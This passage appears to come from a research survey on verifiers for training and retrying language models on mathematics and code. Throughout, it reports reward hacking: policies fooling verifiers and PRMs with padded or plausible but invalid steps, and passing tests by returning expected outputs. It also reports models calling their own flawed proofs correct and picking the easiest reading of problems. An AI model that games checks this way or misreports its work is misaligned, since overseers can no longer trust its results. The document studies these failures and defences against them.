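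They tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of the accepted responses raised it to 95.2%.

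That is a large effect, but the researchers designed the task so that the error was easy to make, trained the model on examples of it beforehand, and had perfectly accurate audits. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would also be a lot of work in a real training run. A run the size of *DeepSeekMath*'s, with over nine million verdicts, would need more than a million audits if the verifier accepted half the responses.

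### Why accuracy measured before training may not last

Developers usually test a verifier on a fixed set of responses, but its false positive rate can rise during training even if the verifier doesn't change. Suppose 1% of the wrong responses in the test set contain a pattern that fools the verifier, and it accepts no other wrong responses. Its false positive rate is then 1%. If the policy learns to put the pattern in 90% of its wrong responses, the rate rises to 90%. Egashira and colleagues observed this kind of rise.

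A policy can also become too strong for a verifier to check reliably, even if it doesn't exploit a particular flaw. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a verifier without reference solutions on responses from models of different strength. The verifier rejected 68% of the weakest model's wrong responses but only 17% of the strongest model's, probably because a strong model's mistakes look more plausible. The study compared fixed models, so it doesn't prove that the same happens as a single policy improves.

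In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model checked the medical answers of the model being trained against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's false positives and false negatives on the trained model's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a more reliable reward alongside the one used for training.

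## How can step scores be added to a reward without being gamed?

Final-answer rewards in GRPO have two weaknesses. Every token in a response gets the same credit, and a group of responses that are all wrong gives no signal. Step scores could help with both by suggesting where a response went wrong and which of several wrong responses got furthest. But most step scores come from a learned model, so training a policy on them risks reward hacking.

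### When a PRM supplies the whole reward

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with each of two rewards. One was the usual check of the final answer. The other ignored the final answer and was the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the grader with the highest ProcessBench score in the comparison above. The model trained on final answers solved 71.11% of GSM8K problems and 39.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 31.16% and 14.2% for the model trained on step scores.

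The second policy had learned to write responses that the PRM scored highly. In a further test on hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly during training while the share of right answers barely changed. High-scoring wrong responses were longer than low-scoring ones, had more steps and overused certain stock words. When Agrawal and colleagues rescored the policy's responses with the Math-Shepherd PRM, the average score was 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the PRM used in training.

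However, the damage varied a lot between runs. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the same step scores reached 92.00% on GSM8K, close to the 92.33% with final answers. The small policy also scored 36.2% on MATH500, a much better result, when the weaker Math-Shepherd PRM supplied the reward. The fall to 31% shows how badly this kind of reward can fail, but it doesn't reliably indicate the typical loss.

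### Using step scores only when every response fails

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, also called VeriGate, leaves the answer checker in charge:

1. The policy writes eight responses, and the checker compares their final answers with the reference.
2. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM.
3. If all eight are right, the PRM stays out too, because the policy can already solve the problem.
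4. If all eight are wrong, the PRM scores every step, and these scores replace the verdicts.

Groups of attempts often contain no correct answer. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups. The small Qwen model initially failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and after one pass through the data it still did so on 39.9%.

Like the step-score version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, VeriGate gives each step credit for itself and for what follows. If r is a step's score and the response has S steps, the credit for step j is

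c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

Every token in the step then gets the advantage

(c_j − mean of all c in the group) ÷ standard deviation of all c in the group

In an example group of three wrong responses with three steps each, the nine sums have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.56.

| Response | Step scores | Sum from each step onwards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 | +2.14, +0.54, −0.89 |
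| B | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 | +1.07, −0.54, −0.89 |
| C | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.00, −0.54, −0.89 |

Ordinary GRPO would give all nine steps an advantage of zero. With step scores, training encourages the first two steps of A and discourages its last one. A and B have the same score on their first step, but A's first step gets twice the advantage because a better step followed it.

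Agrawal and colleagues prove that these advantages stay the same if a change in the policy's style adds the same amount to every sum in the group or multiplies them all by the same positive number. This gives only narrow protection against gaming, because a trick usually appears in some responses before others. The sums also favour long responses. If C opened with three restatements of the problem that the PRM scored at 0.9 each, its first sum would be 3.3, the highest in the group. The answer checker limits such padding, because one right answer in the group switches the step scores off.

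The results for the small policy suggest that this switch, or gate, matters most:

| Reward | AMC | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final answer only | 15.1% | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 3.6% | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of step scores, only when all responses fail | 25.3% | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Step-by-step advantages, always | 7.2% | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| VeriGate | 27.7% | 72.1% | 41.6% |

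Adding the gate alone to the crude product brought GSM8K accuracy back to 71.0%. Step-by-step advantages did much less harm than the ungated product, but helped only a little once the gate was in place.

*VeriGate* reports relative gains over ordinary GRPO that average about 20% for the small policy and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. In percentage points, their average scores over six tests rose by 3.0 and 1.6, and AMC alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the 3.0-point gain. The larger policy's biggest relative gain, 50% on AIME 2024, came from solving one more problem out of 30. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no step scores, scored 44.4% on MATH500, higher than VeriGate.

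VeriGate uses the PRM only on problems that are hard for the policy, and the PRM's scores are probably least reliable on those problems. The scores separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH500 but much less well on harder problem sets, where many correct solutions scored low.

### Withholding step credit from wrong answers

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, put the gate in the opposite place. Their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, decides whether a response is correct and rates its reasoning from 1 to 5. With a rating of p, the reward is

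0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p ÷ 4) if the response is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

A correct response therefore earns 0.7 with the lowest rating and 1 with a rating of 4 or 5. This is more lenient than the reward in the PRIME benchmark study, where a flawed derivation earned nothing.

The gate is meant to stop a particular trick. Most of the problems end with a statement to prove, so a policy can copy the statement as its conclusion and fill the space before it with invalid steps that read well. Tu and colleagues tested the gate by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without it:

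| Process credit for wrong responses | Accuracy | Wrong responses rated 3 or higher |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (hard gate) | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Partial (soft gate) | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| Full (no gate) | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The test set has only 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead amounts to two problems over the soft gate and three over no gate. Tu and colleagues also tried nine settings of the two constants in the hard-gated reward. The other eight scored between 39.4% and 42.8%, about the same as the versions without a hard gate. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence for the gate. The last column is more useful, because it shows that the judge thought fairly well of a third of the wrong responses when nothing held their credit back. (The zero in the top row is probably true by construction.)

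The gate also depends on the judge's verdict. Proofs usually have no final answer to compare, so o3-mini judges whether a proof is correct by checking it against a human reference solution. It gives this verdict and the rating in the same reply. If it marks a bad proof as correct, that proof passes the gate.

The two designs use step information in almost opposite situations:

| Responses in the group | VeriGate | H2R |
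|---|---|---|
| Some right, some wrong | Final answers only | Verdicts, with ratings separating the right responses |
| All right | No signal | Ratings |
| All wrong | Step scores | No signal |

H2R gives no credit for plausible nonsense, but it also gives none for a proof that is sound until its last line. It samples only two responses per problem, so a policy that succeeds 30% of the time learns nothing from the 49% of groups in which both responses fail. Tu and colleagues reduce this loss by putting solutions to easier sub-questions into the training prompts, which makes success more likely. VeriGate can learn from a proof that fails only at the end, but only by relying on the PRM's scores. It ignores those scores whenever any answer in the group is right, so it can't reward a sound solution more than a lucky guess.

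GRPO can also exaggerate small differences in the ratings. If the judge rates two correct responses one point apart, so that they earn 0.9 and 1.0, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1. A wrong and a right response would get the same advantages, so a one-point difference in rating can affect training as strongly as correctness does.

### Steps that a program can check exactly

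A policy has much less to exploit if the step check is exact. In the proof assistant Lean, a proof is a sequence of *tactics*, commands that reduce the current goal to other goals. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) trains a policy on Lean's check of each tactic as well as its check of the whole proof. A tactic without an error is logically valid, but it may still be useless. For example, a tactic can validly reduce the goal of proving that a number is at least 2 to the goal of proving that it is at least 5, which may be false.

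If every valid tactic earned a reward, a policy could raise its score by adding useless ones. Kim and Yun therefore give tactics positive credit only when the whole proof succeeds, in which case each gets 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05. The first error and all later tactics get −0.1, because the later ones build on a broken step. Kim and Yun subtract the group's success rate from these values and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, which usually names the command.

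Suppose one of four proofs succeeds. The first token of each tactic in that proof gets a value of 1.73 + 0.75 = 2.48. In the failed proofs, the first token of each tactic gets −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88 before the first error and −0.93 from the error onwards. If all four proofs fail, the values are −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from it onwards, so training discourages every tactic, but the later ones more. In both cases, valid tactics in a failed proof get negative values, so a model gains nothing by padding the proof with them.

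The gains were small. Kim and Yun trained a 7-billion-parameter prover and gave it 64 attempts at each problem in MiniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean. It solved 56.7% before training, 56.8% after training with tactic rewards alone, 57.9% with the whole-proof verdict alone and 59.2% with both. On ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics, training brought no improvement with 64 attempts. When valid and broken tactics in failed proofs received the same penalty, the prover still solved 58.7% of MiniF2F, so distinguishing between them contributed little there. Lean's verdict on the whole proof was already exact, so the tactic rewards had less to correct.

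A program can also test whether a valid step adds anything. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, used the logic solver Z3 to train models on puzzles, such as working out from clues who lives in which house. The policy writes each deduction both as a sentence and as a formula, and Z3 classifies the formulas:

- A *valid* step follows from the clues and the rules of the puzzle.
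- A *novel* step is valid, does more than restate a clue, and does not already follow from the rules and the earlier steps.
- A *contradictory* step conflicts with the clues, the rules or an earlier step.

Suppose the clues are that Bob lives where tea is served and that tea is served in house 2. The step "Bob lives in house 2" is then novel. After that step, "Bob does not live in house 1" is valid but adds nothing, and "Bob drinks coffee" is contradictory.

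The reward combines these checks with the accuracy of the final answer:

process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction

reward = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process

"Consistency" records whether the steps agree with the final solution, and "parsed" records whether the program could read the formulas. The process term applies only if the formal clues can all be true together. If each component is at most 1, a wrong answer with perfect steps earns 0.60, while a right answer in the proper format earns 0.85 even with no process credit. Wrong answers keep half the credit for good steps but still score below right ones. This is a soft gate, the kind that did worse in H2R, but a policy can fool a language model's rating more easily than it can fool a solver.

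The table shows how many ZebraLogic puzzles each model solved completely after training. The first column takes the better of two prompts.

| Model | Final answer only | Process reward without novelty | Full reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

Without the novelty term, the process reward did worse than rewarding only the final answer for three of the four models. The 4-billion-parameter model's failed attempts averaged 49 steps without the term and 9 with it. Penalising contradictions and rewarding consistency evidently didn't teach the models to make progress.

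### A formal problem can differ from the intended one

An exact check guarantees only that a step follows from the formal version of the problem. In Ali and colleagues' method, the policy writes that version itself by translating the clues. If a clue puts Alice immediately to the left of the cat owner, and the policy writes only that she lives somewhere to the left, Z3 will check the deductions correctly, but for a different puzzle. The program also tests whether the formal clues lead to a unique answer, but mistranslated clues can pass that test. Comparing the final answer with the real solution limits how much a policy can gain from a convenient translation. On the largest puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model's formal reasoning was free of contradictions 64% of the time, but the model solved only 20% of the puzzles.

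Kim and Yun's policy can't rewrite the theorem, because it receives the statement in Lean. But researchers often use language models to translate problems from ordinary mathematics into Lean, and a translation can change the theorem. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, so a translation that uses natural numbers where the original problem uses integers can state a different theorem. Lean will still accept a valid proof of that theorem.

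### Checks that can refute but not certify

For many tasks there is no complete check, only cheap tests that expose some errors. A program that fails one of its public tests is faulty, but a program that passes them all may be faulty too. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this imbalance on responses from Qwen3-4B before training:

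| Check | Rejected responses that were wrong | Accepted responses that were wrong | Wrong responses caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Format and domain rules, ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Model looking for errors, OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The public tests for TACO, a set of programming problems, have a J of about 0.88. Yet nearly two-thirds of the programs they accept are faulty, because few of the programs tested are correct. Ordinary GRPO would reward all the accepted programs, including any that use a shortcut the tests miss.

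Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) learns only from rejections. It makes rejected responses less likely and gives accepted ones no direct reward. Two brakes keep it from pushing too hard. The first weakens the push on a response as its probability falls:

strength = 2 ÷ (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Here Δ is the response's log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the initial model, and β is 0.1. The strength starts at 1 and falls to 0.24 once the log-probability has dropped by 20.

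The second brake multiplies the push by the share of the group that the check accepted. The weight is 0.25 if the check accepted 4 of 16 responses and 0 if it accepted none. VeriGate, by contrast, adds a signal only when all the responses fail. Xu and colleagues argue that making failures less likely helps only if the probability moves to something better, and a group of failures gives no evidence that the policy can produce anything better. VeriGate's PRM provides that evidence if its scores are right.

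Whether NOPO beats GRPO depends on how many attempts the policy gets. The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems for which at least one attempt passed the full set of tests.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.04% | 37.23% | 26.87% |
| 16 | 41.18% | 43.75% | 50.47% |
| 512 | 51.05% | 48.54% | 66.95% |

GRPO is far better than NOPO with one attempt but far worse with many. However, many attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one, and NOPO is designed for tasks without a complete check.

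These policies were also trained on the problems used to evaluate them, although only with the public tests. Three other programming benchmarks give a fairer comparison. With 16 attempts, the policy trained on CodeContests with NOPO averaged 29.5% on them, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% before training. A simpler method that gives accepted responses a tenth of the weight of rejected ones reached 27.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from relying mainly on rejections, and ignoring acceptances as direct rewards added less.

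NOPO needs a check that catches many errors. On OlympiadBench, where the error-checking model caught only 9% to 13% of wrong responses, NOPO scored 0.9 points above GRPO with one policy and 0.5 points below it with another. Long training on mostly negative signals can also make a policy's responses increasingly random, so Xu and colleagues monitored for this and used the last version saved before it happened.

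## Does a verifier's feedback help a model retry a failed attempt?

A rejection is useful outside training too, because the model can try the problem again. In the usual retry loop, the verifier or a separate critic gives feedback on the failed attempt, and the model writes a new one with the feedback and its earlier attempts in its context. This continues until the verifier accepts an attempt or the model runs out of attempts.

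Most experiments on feedback use an answer key or a full set of tests to judge attempts, so the model stops retrying only when its answer is right. In practice, the verifier makes mistakes, so the model can also stop at a wrong answer.

### What the feedback can contain

Suppose a model has to find the area of a circle with radius 3. It uses the formula for the circumference and answers 6π.

| Feedback | Example |
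|---|---|
| Verdict only | "The answer is wrong." |
| Location | "The first error is in step 1." |
| Critique | "Step 1 uses the formula for the circumference, not the area." |
| Hint from a reference solution | "Start from πr²." |
| Leaked answer | "You should have got 9π." |

A model that knows where its error is may still be unable to correct it. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small open models play 50 text-based games with a limit of four model calls. Feedback that gave the location of the failure, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 44 and 42 percentage points over raw error messages. Feedback without the alternatives worked about as well as the raw messages. A list of alternatives turns the repair into a multiple-choice question. Such lists are rarely possible in mathematics, where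 a hint from a reference solution is probably the closest equivalent.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of feedback over up to ten rounds. The solver either was told only that its answer was wrong, wrote its own critique with access to the correct answer, or received a critique from GPT-4.1 mini, which also had the correct answer. With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, eight more (26.7 percentage points) than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On the science questions in GPQA, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

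Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seq@K* that models tend to fix far more of the requirements they had failed when the critic knows the grading criteria. But some models resubmitted the same attempt unchanged, and others fixed everything in the critique but broke something that had worked. Replacing the earlier attempts with a summary sometimes lowered the success rate.

More detailed feedback can make a model do worse. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 was given a set of puzzles, and with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more detailed. With the most helpful combination of prompt and feedback, it solved 68% of the puzzles.

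### How much comes from simply trying again

A model will solve more problems in ten attempts than in one, even if the feedback is useless. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares feedback with plain retries, in which the model sees its failed attempts but no comments on them. Thirteen open models served as both students and teachers. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from the first attempt to the tenth among students tested in all three conditions.

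| Task | Plain retries | Student's own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Plain retries give students roughly half the gain they get from the best teacher. A model's own feedback adds between 1.5 and 6 points, while the best teacher adds between 10 and 17. The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results.

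*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) used GPT-5 to assess why an OpenAI model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 6,630 cases, and GPT-5 attributed 47.7% of the changes to the feedback. Such attributions are weaker evidence than a comparison with plain retries, but the two methods give similar shares.

In the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, most of the improvement came early. The second attempt brought 31% to 58% of the total gain, depending on the task, and the first five brought 71% to 87%. The gain depended more on which model received the feedback than on which model gave it. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead.

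A developer's practical alternative to a retry is often a fresh attempt that ignores the failed one. A retry costs more because the model has to read its earlier work and the feedback, but it may succeed sooner. Yen and colleagues compared the two at equal cost and found that retrying with feedback often had a higher success rate. The difference was largest on DKR, a test of specialist reasoning, where up to five fresh attempts solved at most about 14% of the tasks. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% in five attempts.

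The results of independent attempts are also a poor predictor of how well a model will use feedback. On HumanEval Pro, a programming test, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart after five independent attempts. When the models received details of the failed tests between attempts, the gap grew to 51.7 points. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions, feedback shrank the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7.

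### When and where to revise

*GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) splits revision into deciding whether a solution needs revising, where to start and how to change it. The experiments used Llama 2 models on school arithmetic, with no outside feedback at test time.

An ORM is better suited to deciding when to revise a solution than where to revise it. Its score partway through a solution predicts whether the model that produced its training data will reach the right answer. If that model usually fails at division, the ORM may give a division problem a low score before the solution begins. Havrilla and colleagues therefore trained a second model on step labels from eight sampled continuations, much like the hard labels in *Math-Shepherd*. With 13 billion parameters, this stepwise model judged 81% of GSM8K steps correctly, compared with 73% for the ORM. The ORM was more accurate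 on whole solutions, judging 85% correctly compared with 80% for the stepwise model.

They also trained two kinds of revision. A *global* revision rewrites the whole solution, while a *local* revision keeps everything before the first suspected error and continues from there. Each fixed about 28% of the 13-billion-parameter model's wrong GSM8K solutions, and at least one of the two fixed 41%, so they often succeeded on different problems. A local revision works well for a mistake near the end. A global revision can try a different approach when a valid beginning leads to a calculation the model is bad at.

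Revising every solution, right or wrong, hardly improved accuracy, and global revision with the smaller model lowered it. The refiners could repair many wrong solutions but could not identify which solutions to leave unchanged. Using the ORM to choose among the original and the two revisions solved much of this problem and raised accuracy from 53% to 65%.

Part of that gain comes from having three solutions to choose from. Havrilla and colleagues also let the ORM pick from three independent solutions, and revision still scored about 8 points higher on GSM8K. On SVAMP, an easier test, independent solutions were much more competitive. The refiners had also trained on pairs of wrong and corrected solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of seeing a failed attempt.

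### Why the gains level off

Jiang and colleagues tested how much good feedback could improve a model's answers. GPT-4.1 mini provided the feedback, with access to the correct answer, a full solution if the dataset had one, and all the earlier attempts. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics.

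Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then much more slowly. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15 to 25 points below their target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. The target is the accuracy an ideal solver would reach by following all the feedback it received, so it accounts for faulty feedback.

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that the two Claude solvers still made after ten rounds by cause. It attributed 63% to 100% of these errors, depending on the task and solver, to the solver's failure to apply clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Two people checked a sample of 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

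Jiang and colleagues call this failure *feedback friction*, but they could not find its cause. A solver's initial confidence did not predict whether it would correct its answer after feedback. Neither did the number of reasoning steps a problem needs or, for trivia questions, how well known the subject is. Different solvers also kept failing on different questions, so the questions alone cannot explain the failures.

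Some of this friction may arise because a model understands that a step is wrong but lacks the ability to do it correctly. In one task, solvers had to multiply five-digit numbers under unfamiliar rules borrowed from base 16, and none got more than 20% right after ten rounds. The category of failing to apply feedback includes both solvers that ignore advice and solvers that try to follow it but fail.

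On multiple-choice questions, however, the solvers often kept choosing the same one or two options after the verifier had rejected them. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected one would need at most four attempts.

Raising the randomness of the solver's output from round to round hardly helped. Sampling 25 answers in each round and discarding those that had already failed worked better, although accuracy stayed below the target. This takes far more compute, and on multiple-choice questions part of the gain must come from eliminating options rather than better reasoning.

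### When feedback gives the answer away

A critic that knows the answer may reveal it, in which case a successful retry shows only that the solver can copy it. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) defines *answer leakage* as any explicit statement of the correct answer in the feedback. It instructs the critic not to reveal the answer, then scans each message and masks any leaks. Jiang and colleagues use a similar filter that replaces the complete final answer with the word "masked".

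This filter removes only the most obvious leaks. In the circle example, it would hide "9π" but leave "square the radius to get 9, then multiply by π", so the solver would have only the last step to do. Jiang and colleagues deliberately leave intermediate steps visible to keep the critique understandable. On their ordinary five-digit multiplication task, the reference solutions break the calculation into small products and sums. Feedback that quotes these partial results could leave the solver with little more than an addition. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect on that task, but some of the improvement may come from leaked intermediate results.

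Telling a solver only whether its answer is right also leaks information. If a solver that knows nothing about the subject guesses at random among four options and never repeats a guess, its success rate rises from 25% after one attempt to 50% after two and 100% after four. Yen and colleagues note that raw reports from programming tests can even include the expected outputs. A program could then pass by returning those outputs for the tested inputs, unless separate hidden tests decide whether the repair succeeded.

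Withholding the answer from the critic avoids the most direct kind of leak. The critic has to find the error on its own, as it would on a problem that nobody has solved. Cupiał and colleagues withheld the answer in their baseline setup because critics, especially small ones, tend to give away a solution when they have one. They also tried giving critics the answer or a full solution, which helped only for some tasks and models.

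### The danger of retrying until something passes

The loop has another problem when the verifier makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, f the verifier's false positive rate and g its false negative rate. Suppose the attempts are independent and the verifier's error rates stay the same. The verifier then accepts a correct attempt with probability p(1 − g) and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The loop discards everything else, so the share of accepted work that is correct is

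p(1 − g) ÷ [p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f]

This is the verifier's precision. As with lucky guesses in best-of-n selection, more attempts cannot raise it, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same limit for unit tests and language-model judges. With f and g both at 10%, the results are:

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts until acceptance | Accepted work that is correct |
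|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2.0 | 90% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 69% |
| 5% | 7.1 | 32% |
| 1% | 9.3 | 8% |

On hard problems, a verifier's false positives matter far more than its false negatives. When 5% of attempts are correct, eliminating false negatives raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 32% to 34%, while cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% raises it to 83%.

Feedback changes the calculation because the attempts are no longer independent. Useful feedback raises the success rate p, but it also shows the model why the verifier rejected its attempt, and the model can change whatever caused the rejection without fixing the mistake. Suppose feedback doubles the success rate from 5% to 10% but also doubles the false positive rate from 10% to 20%. The loop then accepts an attempt sooner, but the share of accepted attempts that are correct is 33%, practically the same as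 before.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

When a model retries using a verifier's critiques, the verifier's criticisms must be accurate as well as its scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof verifier that works without reference solutions. It lists the problems in a proof, then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

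At first, the verifier's reward depended on its output format and on how close its score was to the experts' score. A verifier could earn the full reward for scoring a bad proof 0 even if it invented the mistake. A model retrying the proof with that feedback would try to fix a mistake that did not exist and might miss the real one.

Shao and colleagues added a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the problems a verifier lists are real and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate score with an invented reason receives little reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. This may overstate the improvement, because the same meta-verifier was used for both the reward and the evaluation.

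The model that writes the proofs needs a similar incentive. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it with the reward

0.76 × quality of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

In training, a model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong with the proof and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. After this training, the model could revise its own proofs until it found no more problems or ran out of attempts. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average score improved as the limit rose from one attempt to eight. However, the verifier gave those scores, and the model had been trained to score well with it.

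For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a much larger search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each of these with eight of its criticisms, preferring those that report a problem, and writes a revised proof for each pair.
4. It repeats the process for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

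Each round can thus produce 512 revised proofs. If each gets 64 checks, a single round needs almost 33,000 of them.

Requiring a proof to pass every check is a strong defence against flaws that the verifier catches only occasionally. If each of 64 independent checks has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the flawed proof has about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. But the rule can also reject many sound proofs. If each check wrongly reports a flaw 1% of the time, a sound proof has only a 53% chance of passing all 64.

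Human experts marked the best proofs from this search. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for most of the other problems the model correctly identified what was still wrong with its proofs. These results show that the complete system works very well, but they don't separate the effect of the criticisms from the effect of writing so many proofs.

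### Retrying on open research problems

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, also works without a reference solution. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes three possible verdicts on a solution. If it is judged correct, it becomes the final output. If it has minor faults, it goes to a reviser, and if it has a critical flaw, the generator starts again. The agent may also give up.

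Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, found that a model notices more of its own mistakes when a separate step checks the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that long reasoning may make a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is. Their system, Aletheia, returned solutions to 29 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems, with 96% accuracy on those 29. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, with accuracy above 82% on the ones it answered.

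The results on open problems were much worse. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. The verifier let 212 responses through, and mathematicians were able to judge 200 of these as right or wrong:

| Expert judgement | Responses | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
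| Valid for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The retry formula predicts this kind of drop. Aletheia probably had a very low success rate on most of these problems, so most of the solutions accepted by even a fairly good verifier would be wrong. The verifier may also have been less reliable on research mathematics, and the results can't distinguish between the two causes. The 50 responses in the middle row had a different weakness. They correctly proved some interpretation of the problem, often a trivial one, because Aletheia tended to interpret ambiguous problems in whatever way made them easiest.

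The model used in this run was substantially weaker than the versions from early 2026. Feng, Trinh and colleagues tested two of those versions on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Aletheia offered solutions to the same six problems in both runs, and for each problem a majority of experts accepted at least one of the two solutions. However, only nine of the twelve solutions were right, so a user who could not tell which run to trust would have seen a wrong solution a quarter of the time.

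*QED* (2026), an open-source proof system, had a better record, but on a smaller sample. It keeps the prover and the verifier in separate contexts to avoid circular reasoning. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects, and experts then accepted all 17.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues also compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which explores many ideas in parallel but lacks Aletheia's separate loop of checking and revision. With the same underlying model and about twice the compute, Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved. That comparison favours Aletheia because it leaves out any problems that only Deep Think could solve. On the PhD-level exercises, which are a fairer test, Aletheia scored about 46%, while Deep Think reached at most about 38% at any level of compute.

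### Repairing programs from exact error reports

False positives are much less of a concern with a formal verifier. In the programming language Dafny, the author writes a specification of what a program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the program always meets it. If the specification matches what its author intended, a program that passes is correct. When the proof fails, Dafny reports which condition it could not prove, which should help a model fix the program.

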